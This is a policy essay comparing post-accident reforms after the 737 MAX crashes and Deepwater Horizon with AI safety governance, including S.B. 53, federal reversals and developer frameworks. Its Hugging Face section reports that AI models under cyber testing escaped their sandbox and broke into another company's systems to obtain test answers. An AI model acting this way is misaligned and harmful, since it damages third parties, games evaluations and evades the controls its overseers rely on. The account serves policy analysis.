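In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing for training and overseeing its factory workers poorly, and found the FAA's oversight ineffective. The 2020 reform had concentrated on design rather than manufacturing, where this failure occurred. In September 2025 the FAA nevertheless gave Boeing back some of its authority to approve individual MAX aircraft for flight, which the agency had taken away in 2019.

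### Deepwater Horizon

Officials responded faster to the Deepwater Horizon disaster because they made most of their changes without Congress. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July.

Public attention was intense but brief. *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan's chapter in *Policy Shock*, counts 20 articles on offshore oil and gas in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* in March 2010 and more than 200 in May. By August the number was approaching its usual level. In a March 2010 Gallup poll, people who prioritized energy production over the environment led by seven percentage points. A month into the spill, those who prioritized the environment led by 16 points. By March 2011, energy was ahead again by nine.

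Congress followed a similar course. In the fourteen years before the spill, the offshore regulator testified at only one hearing with a substantial discussion of regulation. It or its successor testified at 13 such hearings in 2010, seven in 2011 and three in 2012. In July 2010 the House passed a bill that would have tightened drilling safety, but it died in the Senate, and Congress never passed a comprehensive replacement.

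One early reform supports Kingdon's point that solutions have to be ready in advance. In October 2010 the regulator required oil companies to adopt formal plans for identifying and managing hazards, which the industry's trade association already recommended. The regulator and the association had been working on the idea together since the early 1990s, and the regulator had taken its first steps towards a rule in 2006, but Carrigan credits the spill with making the plans compulsory.

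Haste also caused some trouble. A court struck down a June 2010 safety directive because the regulator had skipped public comment. By then the regulator had issued an interim rule that included much of the same content, so the court's decision made little practical difference.

The most dramatic reform was the break-up of the regulator. The Minerals Management Service had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated their safety. Within a month of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered its division into three agencies. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* credits the separation of leasing and safety to an independent commission that found dangerous conflicts of interest. But Salazar ordered the split before the commission reported. Its findings may have helped shape the details,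 since the reorganisation took until October 2011.

Carrigan concludes that the break-up was largely symbolic, because it barely changed how the staff worked together. The break-up also undid a remedy for an earlier scandal. The Interior Department had created the Service in 1982, after failing for decades to collect all the royalties that oil companies owed. A congressional committee complained at the time that splitting the work between agencies had caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

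In July 2026 the Department of the Interior changed course again. Its *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* merged the leasing and safety agencies, once more citing duplication, and left royalty collection separate. The order attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to failures by companies. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that people who had investigated the old regulator warned that the merger could weaken oversight. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, reports that when the department began the merger in April, it had given few details of how safety inspectors would stay independent of the officials who sell leases.

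The written rules have lasted better. In April 2016, six years after the explosion, the safety agency issued a detailed rule on well control, covering well design and the blowout preventers that are supposed to seal wells in an emergency. The first Trump administration loosened the rule in 2019 but left about four-fifths of its provisions unchanged, by the agency's count. The Biden administration restored some of the stricter requirements in 2023. Under the July 2026 order, the well control and safety management rules remain in force.

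| Reform | Time after the accident | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the 737 MAX in the United States | 3 days after the second crash | Lifted after 20 months |
| Aircraft certification law | 21 months after the second crash | In force, with one requirement waived for two models |
| Suspension of deep-water drilling | Under 6 weeks | Lifted in October 2010 |
| Break-up of the offshore regulator | Ordered within 1 month, complete after 17 | Largely reversed in July 2026 |
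| Offshore safety management rule | 6 months | Expanded in 2013 and still in force |
| Well control rule | 6 years | Loosened in 2019, partly restored in 2023 and still in force |

The slowness of rulemaking probably helped protect the offshore rules. One secretary could split the regulator by order and another could reunite most of it the same way, but repealing the well control rule would require a full rulemaking. People who want lasting reforms after an accident therefore have some reason to want rules that are hard to change.

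### The break-in at Hugging Face

Frontier AI had an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models escaped their isolated test environment, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. METR's review in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

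Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and made it public on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

OpenAI changed its practices quickly. It deactivated the unreleased model involved, imposed stricter controls that slowed its research, and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine what the models had done. By 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company had paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and begun rewriting its framework.

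The break-in was not the only cause of these changes. OpenAI said they were not simply a reaction to it, and the company had also just concluded that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber ability. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Kingdon thought that people may see one accident as a fluke but two close together as a trend, which may partly explain why these incidents had such an effect inside the companies.

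A company can also end a pause as easily as it begins one. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, though it paused other work after further incidents in September. Its stricter testing practices may last longer than the pauses, but that is mostly up to OpenAI.

The government has responded mostly with investigation and persuasion. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. An official told Reuters that month that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The commission's investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, so it doesn't count as a response. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary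 and unenforceable in court.

As of December 2026, the break-in does not seem to have led to any new binding duty on frontier developers. Illinois's audit requirement became law in the same month as the break-in, but the state's legislature had approved it beforehand. Five months is a short time for lawmakers to respond. Congress took 21 months to legislate after the second MAX crash. Most state legislatures had also finished their regular sessions by July, so the 2027 sessions will be a fairer test.

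Legislators would have a specific fix to make in S.B. 53, because most of its definition of a reportable incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It doesn't apply to a test designed to elicit that behaviour, so lawyers could argue about whether the break-in qualified. A clearer rule would cover any case where a model under test gets into somebody else's systems without permission.

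The break-in lacks some of the features that Balleisen associates with significant reform. Its victim was a company, nobody was injured, and it produced no memorable pictures. Hugging Face stopped it, so a defender of the present system could describe it as a success, as the nuclear industry described Three Mile Island. OpenAI and Hugging Face also both saw it as support for views they already held. OpenAI concluded that defenders need access to models with advanced cyber skills. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said it proved his company's long-held view that AI safety requires openness.

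### Correction or another layer?

The break-in revealed a weakness in the template as well as in OpenAI's computer systems. Frameworks encourage developers to test a model's full abilities, which can mean switching safeguards off. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model there, so a dangerous test could take place before the strictest protections applied.

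OpenAI responded by strengthening containment and monitoring during tests, which is a sensible repair but leaves capability thresholds in place. The aviation law similarly kept delegation but added more supervision, and the offshore regulator added duties to an industry standard. In all three cases, the accident led people to add protections to the existing approach rather than replace it.

Adding a layer is the right response if the underlying approach is sound. An accident can show which part failed, but it seldom shows whether a different system would have done better. The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, is good evidence that tests need stronger containment, but much weaker evidence on whether regulators should replace thresholds with limits on the probability of an accident.

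Layers of protection can also weaken one another. Lori Bennear, an economist who wrote about offshore drilling for *Regulatory Breakdown*, argues that when regulation relies on several fail-safes, a company watching its costs has less reason to maintain each one. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States* summarizes her argument. An AI developer with an outside auditor, a monitoring system and a safety board might similarly test less carefully because it expects others to catch its mistakes.

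A crisis can even create lock-in, if legislators write a poor rule in a hurry and then lose interest. Roberta Romano, a legal scholar who contributed to the same book, proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date so that legislators have to reconsider them in calmer conditions. Carrigan suggests that a symbolic reform such as the agency break-up can also be a safeguard, because it satisfies the demand for action without committing the country to a policy it will soon regret.

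Carrigan's argument assumes that opinion before and after the spill was the public's real view, and that opinion during it was a temporary disturbance. But drilling did not become safer when newspapers lost interest. People may have changed their minds because they weighed the risk against the price of fuel, or because they stopped thinking about the risk. Giving rules an expiry date seems the better safeguard, provided that a good rule doesn't lapse simply because nobody is paying attention.

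### Relying on harm

In the sceptical argument, a disaster is a way out of a bad rule, but under the remediability test the deaths count as part of what it takes to change the rule. After the Lion Air crash, the same model of plane kept flying for four and a half months, and then a second crash killed 157 people. The law that followed may prevent other deaths, but it would have been far better to find the weakness in certification without a disaster.

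The aviation industry can learn from crashes because each one does limited damage and investigators can usually establish what happened. An AI accident that killed as many people as either MAX crash would be the kind of catastrophe that frameworks under S.B. 53 are meant to prevent, and the worst outcomes developers describe would be much larger. It makes little sense to rely on the first catastrophe to reveal that the frameworks were inadequate.

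Disasters also reveal only some of the flaws in safety rules. A serious gap in a framework may go unnoticed for years because developers have been lucky. Other dangers may cause harm gradually, as asbestos did, without producing a focusing event. When an accident does happen, it may draw attention to whichever problem is most visible.

Near misses offer lessons with less harm than accidents, and the Hugging Face break-in came close to being one. But they put less pressure on legislators, so somebody has to investigate them thoroughly and keep asking whether anyone has acted on the findings. Balleisen suggests a permanent, independent body for this, like the NTSB or the Dutch Safety Board. METR and Redwood did part of that job in August, but at OpenAI's invitation. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but it can investigate a crash without the manufacturer's permission.

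## Is instability the larger danger in the United States?

Federal AI policy has changed direction several times since 2023, usually without an accident to prompt the change. This raises a different worry from lock-in, that the government may reverse itself so often that companies can't predict which rules will apply to them. A lasting but mediocre rule may then do less harm than a series of better, short-lived ones, because people won't plan much around a rule they expect to disappear.

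In December 2024, Leicht warned that President Biden's executive order on AI and the power of the government's AI Safety Institute were in danger because safety advocates had not protected either from partisan politics. President Trump revoked the order seven weeks later.

### Federal policy since 2023

| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signed an executive order on AI safety | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
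| November 2023 | The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute | The department changed its name and mission in June 2025 |
| 13 January 2025 | The Commerce Department issued the "diffusion rule" on chip exports | The department announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025 |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | The White House looked for other ways to stop state laws |
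| 11 December 2025 | Trump signed an order against state AI laws | No court has struck down a state AI law as a result |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a light national standard | Congress has not passed one |
| June 2026 | Trump signed an order on voluntary government testing before release | In September, outside groups were asking to see the testing framework |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies signed an accord on safety controls | The first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

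The main duty that Biden's order placed on frontier developers was to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. The duty applied to companies training the largest models and was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule making the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order, so the duty ended before anyone could judge whether the reports were useful.

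The diffusion rule was even shorter-lived. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office. It let eighteen close allies buy advanced AI chips almost freely, limited sales to most other countries, and kept China largely shut out. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

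Chip policy has kept changing since. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, but by July officials had promised the licences. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, another advanced Nvidia chip. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. In November the department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

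The AI Safety Institute has changed less than its new name suggests. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and was told to serve as the industry's main contact in government, test models for threats to national security and oppose burdensome foreign rules. It kept its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By June 2026, according to CSIS, it had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

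Policy has also shifted within the Trump administration. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Two months later Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, officials then explored a government review of the most capable models before release, but hesitated over whether to make it mandatory. The June order made it voluntary. The framework for these reviews was still not public in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see it before writing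 a law.

### The White House accord

The September accord comes closer to the state laws that the White House had opposed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks whether those controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

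The government does not appoint auditors or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set the first dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then.

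A company that misses these dates breaks no law, and a later president could ignore the accord. Still, the accord could give auditors clients and established methods a year before Illinois's mandatory audits begin in 2028, and before most legislatures have decided what an audit should examine. Those methods could outlast the accord.

The administration has created new offices as quickly as new policies. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" in October, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A month later, the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Less than a year earlier, Trump had ordered the same department to form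 a task force to challenge state AI laws. Officials can create such bodies, and their successors can dissolve them, without Congress.

### Where preemption stands

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the White House turned to executive power after the Senate rejected the moratorium. The December 2025 order required the attorney general to set up the litigation task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

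EPIC replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. Its claim about the president is well supported, since he can't repeal a state law by order. Its claim about the commission is harder to judge, because agencies can sometimes preempt state rules if Congress has given them the authority. Colorado replaced its law before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department, so they didn't settle the question.

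A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would codify existing federal programmes and preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the new state laws.

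That version set a ceiling on what states could require. In November Trahan outlined a version that sets a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted at the end of the month that she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and she might go ahead without him.

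The November elections improved the chances of a floor. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 votes in a full Senate and 290 in a full House.

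### How reversals do harm

Companies have a reason to put off preparing for a rule that may not last. Suppose a reporting rule takes effect next year, and a developer can build the necessary system now for $10 million, which is wasted if the government drops the rule. If the developer waits until the rule's fate is clear, it pays $12 million for a rushed version if the rule survives and nothing if it doesn't. At even odds, waiting costs $6 million on average, so the developer waits. It should build now only if it thinks the rule has a better than 83% chance of surviving (10 ÷ 12). The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company might delay even if it considers the rule sensible.

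The company can reduce the risk by starting with the work that every likely version of the rule would require. For frontier AI, that means writing a framework and assessing risks, since CSIS found both duties in all nine texts it compared. Volatility may therefore strengthen the common template, because work on the shared parts is the least likely to be wasted.

Agencies may also lose experts who can test frontier models, since these people have other offers and a new mission every few years gives them another reason to leave. Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. One departure is weak evidence, though, and CAISI's later agreements suggest that companies still thought it worth working with.

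Third, instability puts credibility at risk. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for a review of every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under the previous administration. It also recommended changing or setting aside final orders and settlements that "unduly burden AI innovation". This gives companies under investigation more reason to stall until the next election.

The best-known study of such effects covers the whole economy. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), the economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index from the share of articles in each of ten large American newspapers that contained at least one term from each of three groups: "economic" or "economy"; "uncertain" or "uncertainty"; and policy terms such as "Congress", "regulation" and "White House".

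When the index rose, firms that relied heavily on government contracts tended to invest and hire less than other firms. A rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 foreshadowed falls of about 6% in total investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment.

The index measures how much newspapers write about uncertainty, not how often policy changes. It can rise over a bill that never passes and may stay low under a bad rule that everyone expects to last. The results for the national economy also don't establish cause and effect, since governments often change policy when they see trouble coming. The study doesn't examine whether developers facing uncertain rules spend less on testing their models. It is good evidence that uncertainty can make firms hold back, but it doesn't show how much federal reversals have harmed AI safety.

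Industry groups say the uncertainty comes mainly from the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate has little bearing on frontier safety laws, which apply to only a few developers. The group's head, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He worries that states will define AI products differently, leaving companies unsure which laws cover them.

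### Can policy be volatile and locked in at once?

Volatility and lock-in can coexist because parts of a policy change at different speeds. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, but its stopgap threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations has since spread beyond California to Utah's failed bill and the FRONTIER Act. Revoking the order may have helped preserve the threshold, because it also cancelled the Commerce Secretary's assignment to define a better one.

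Federal reversals could have a similar effect on whole laws. Without a lasting federal duty, developers have good reason to organise their compliance around S.B. 53 and the EU's Code. OpenAI already uses one compliance framework for both, but it would have had to obey California's law anyway, so this doesn't prove that federal instability drove the choice. Better evidence would be developers opposing a superior federal rule because they had already built their systems around the state one.

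Federal preemption could turn this informal convergence into lock-in. Illinois could require audits because no federal law stopped it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding anything new in the areas it covers, so only Congress could fix any weakness in the template. Congress took 25 years to fix the chemicals law after a court exposed its main defect. Preemption would give companies the predictability they want but remove the easiest way to improve on the first template.

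A temporary freeze would be less dangerous, because Congress would have to act again to extend it. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, still thinks it would be too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the event Keith covered.

Trahan's floor would let states go further, but it might favour stricter versions of the same template over different approaches. A court could easily decide that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is more protective than a 15-day one. It would have more trouble judging a state law that replaced capability thresholds with limits on the probability of an accident, because the two have no common scale. A legislature that passed such a law would risk years of litigation over whether it counted as "more protective".

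### Reversal as learning

The same sequence of events can look like a government correcting its mistakes. The administration took more interest in testing after Mythos showed what a new model could do to software. The November rule on chips closed a loophole in earlier controls. The accord followed several incidents in which developers' models broke into other organisations' systems, and it calls on companies to prevent such break-ins. In each case officials had learned something about the technology or the existing rules, and a more rigid system might have responded more slowly.

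Other reversals don't fit this description. Trump revoked Biden's order without waiting for an evaluation of the reporting duty. The Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule before its main requirements took effect. These decisions may have been right, but officials could not have based them on how the rules worked in practice, and they lost the chance to find out by ending the rules so early.

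In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. A government that changes course in response to voters is doing its job. But election results don't show whether a particular threshold covers the right models, so officials still need to collect that evidence between elections.

The reversals also look smaller when examined in detail. CSIS observes that the AI Action Plan broadly continues earlier policy in proposing to fund research on AI control, develop testing and evaluate risks to national security. Trump's officials dropped "safety" from the institute's name and then had it test more companies' models. The binding reporting duty ended with the change of president, but voluntary testing has so far continued.

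### Which instruments last

Executive orders are the easiest of these instruments to undo. Biden's AI order lasted 448 days. Trump's order against state AI laws will probably remain while he is president, but his successor could revoke it on the first day in office.

Agency rules are usually harder to remove, since an agency must normally propose the repeal and invite public comment. The diffusion rule lasted only four months because Congress exempts export controls from that procedure. Agency rules therefore offer little stability where the agency can skip those steps.

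Statutes tend to last longer. The National AI Initiative Act became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) was still citing it five years later, after two changes of administration. But the Act mostly directs agencies to coordinate research, so nobody had much reason to attack it. A statute that imposed costs on powerful companies might have faced more opposition.

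Trump himself recently used legislation, signing a law in December 2026 to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The law also requires new data centres to have plans to cover the cost of their extra electricity demand or build their own supply. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026), an Associated Press report, calls it a rare case of Trump working with Democrats instead of relying on executive orders or Republican votes. A later president who disliked the law's terms would need Congress to change them. The June House draft on AI would similarly have given some existing programmes a basis in statute, which is close to what Leicht recommended for the safety institutes.

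State frontier laws should last longer than federal orders, but they are too new to know. Counting from the governor's signature, S.B. 53 will have lasted as long as Biden's order only on 21 December 2026. For now, instability is the larger danger at the federal level, where a binding duty on frontier developers has already disappeared. In the states, lock-in is still mostly a predicted danger, and a federal ceiling would make it more likely.

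## Which parts of a safety framework harden first?

Some parts of a framework are much harder to change than others. A developer can usually replace a test without asking anybody, but changing S.B. 53's definition of a catastrophe requires a vote of California's legislature. The table divides a framework and the laws around it into seven layers.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who would have to move together | What others have built on it |
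|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | The developer's technical staff | Nobody else | Comparisons between one model and the next |
| Safeguards | The developer | Usually nobody else | Monitoring systems, access schemes, security certificates |
| Capability thresholds | The developer | Nobody formally, though companies watch their rivals' thresholds | Safeguards, risk reports, release decisions |
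| Risk categories | The developer in its voluntary policy; lawmakers and the EU's AI Office in legal texts | In the EU, the AI Office and the companies that sign its Code | Thresholds and the specialists who test for them |
| Legal definitions and numbers | Mostly legislatures | Several legislatures, if their laws are to keep matching | Compliance frameworks and incident reports |
| Duty to publish a framework | Legislatures | Every jurisdiction that has the duty | Penalties for false statements, audits of compliance |
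| Bodies that audit or receive reports | Legislatures, and companies that hire auditors | Lawmakers, developers and the auditors | Contracts, staff, working methods |

### Tests and safeguards

Developers have changed their tests most easily. Anthropic's first policy called for using 1% of a model's computing to draw out its abilities, and for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped both figures after thirteen months because new research can make a specific method outdated. It also gave up on having its board approve tests in advance, since the most accurate tests changed too often.

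Safeguards have also become less fixed. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid", and OpenAI warns readers of its Preparedness Framework not to treat its examples as a checklist. A developer can also add a safeguard without revising its framework. In August 2026, a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced software that monitors a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. Constantin reports that the software is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI required the monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models while it was still rewriting the framework.

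Security is a partial exception because an audit business already exists. OpenAI says its security programme follows four international standards, including ISO 27001, and that outside auditors check it. Those standards are older than frontier AI, and business customers often ask for the certificates. A developer would probably keep a certified practice even if its engineers thought it had become pointless. But it could still add better protection, so the likely result is some wasted work.

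### Two documents from one company

The best evidence on the middle layers comes from comparing two documents that OpenAI maintains. It published the newer one, its compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the voluntary Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
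|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risk categories | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
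| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, with none yet for manipulation |
| Response to the top level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No fixed response; OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Who decides on changes | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | The legal department oversees changes, and two boards review material ones |
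| Deadline for publishing changes | None given | 30 days for material changes |

The capability thresholds hardly differ between the two documents. For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Both documents measure a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. The top cyber threshold is also nearly identical.

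S.B. 53 leaves thresholds to the developer, so no law dictated this wording. OpenAI seems to have reused what it had already written, which is the easiest way to produce a legal document. It can still change a threshold whenever it likes, but for a material change it must now revise two texts and publish its reasons for revising one of them. This extra work makes thresholds only slightly harder to change.

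Companies have also borrowed from one another. OpenAI notes that its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, which record what a model can do and how well it is protected, parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic introduced its versions in October 2024 and has since reorganised its policy around broader Risk Reports, while OpenAI's framework still used both older reports when the company assessed Astra in September 2026. The older format may suit OpenAI, but a borrowed format can remain in use after the company that introduced it has changed its own, even when the borrower is free to change too.

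### The categories that came back

Risk categories have proved stickier than thresholds once a law or an official code names them. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the clearest case.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the 2023 Preparedness Framework defined the Critical level for persuasion as a model that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief. OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, when it adopted five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely. A risk must have a plausible route to severe harm, and the ability that would cause the harm must be measurable. The harm must also meet OpenAI's definition of severe, be impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, and be either immediate or beyond repair.

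OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and argued that many of its dangers need a response from society as a whole. thezvi found this unconvincing, because a risk can call for a wider response and still be something a developer should track. He reports that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, recommended putting persuasion back at least as a subject for research. (A model's opinion of its maker's policy is not worth much as evidence.)

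Thirteen months later the Governance Framework reintroduced the subject as "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion. The framework's four categories are the same four that the EU's Code requires signatories to assess. OpenAI still thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better against manipulation than testing it beforehand.

Anthropic also has less freedom to drop risks from its legal framework than from its voluntary policy, because S.B. 53's definition of catastrophic risk names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework covering all of these, along with sabotage and loss of control. Two months later, it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds in its voluntary policy, which has no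 separate threshold for cyberattacks either.

At both companies, the legal document covers risks that the voluntary one leaves out. This is reasonable evidence that law hardens the list of risks, and here it has probably done some good. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable gives a company a reason to neglect dangers that nobody can test for well, and a list in law partly corrects for that. But OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, so the law has kept that risk on the list without yet adding much detail about it.

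On self-improvement, the Preparedness Framework is the more specific document. A model reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be OpenAI making each generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The Governance Framework mentions self-improvement under loss of control, but its tiers there describe how independently and deceptively a model can act, not how fast research is going. Anyone who relied on this legal document alone would miss the threshold that may matter most if AI begins to speed up its own development.

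### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

S.B. 53 sets its harm threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York changed its casualty threshold to 50 as well before its own law took effect, and a state that now chose a different number would make the state thresholds inconsistent.

The definition has also shaped company documents. The Governance Framework repeats California's figures but mentions only fatalities, while the statute also counts serious injuries. The omission may not matter, because OpenAI gives the figures as an example of severe harm. The framework's description of loss of control includes conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it, and S.B. 53 lists the same crimes.

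The voluntary policies address much larger harms. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at least 40 times California's in lives and 200 times in money. Anthropic gives no figure in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. A footnote says that Anthropic deals with statutory definitions, such as the one in S.B. 53, in separate compliance frameworks.

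An attack that killed 60 people would thus count as a catastrophe in California but fall below the level of harm that either voluntary policy mainly addresses. In practice this gap matters less than it appears to, because a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might lead to 60 deaths or 60,000, and OpenAI uses the same threshold for it in both documents. The lower figure matters more for smaller attacks, which a company could ignore if it planned only for the worst.

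The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. Manipulating an election could therefore qualify even if nobody died, but it would be hard to fit under S.B. 53. The drawback of the Act's broad wording is that readers can disagree about whether it covers a given risk. However, the AI Office can adjust how it applies that wording through the Code, while only a legislature can change the figure of 50 in S.B. 53.

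The American definition has hardened quickly, though probably without much harm so far. A threshold of fifty deaths will mean the same in 2030 as in 2025, unlike one based on a count of training operations. Critics have a stronger case against the phrase "single incident", which makes it hard to count harm that builds up slowly, as it did with asbestos. OpenAI's voluntary criteria have much the same gap because they favour harms that people feel at once, so in this respect the law did not stop the companies from using a better definition they already had.

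### Does separation free the policy or weaken the law?

It may be good for a developer to keep its voluntary safety policy separate from the document it writes to comply with the law. The legal document has to satisfy regulators in several places, and lawyers will be cautious about every change to it. If it contained the whole safety policy, staff might hesitate to try a new threshold they could later regret. Anthropic says it wants its voluntary policy to stay focused on the central measures instead of growing to cover every legal obligation.

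Besides legal review, a company's own rules can slow a revision. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the voluntary policy after consulting the company's trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. On paper, this is stricter than S.B. 53, which lets a developer publish a change after making it. Anthropic has still revised its policy often since that law took effect. Frequent revision is therefore compatible with separation, but this evidence doesn't show that separation was necessary for it.

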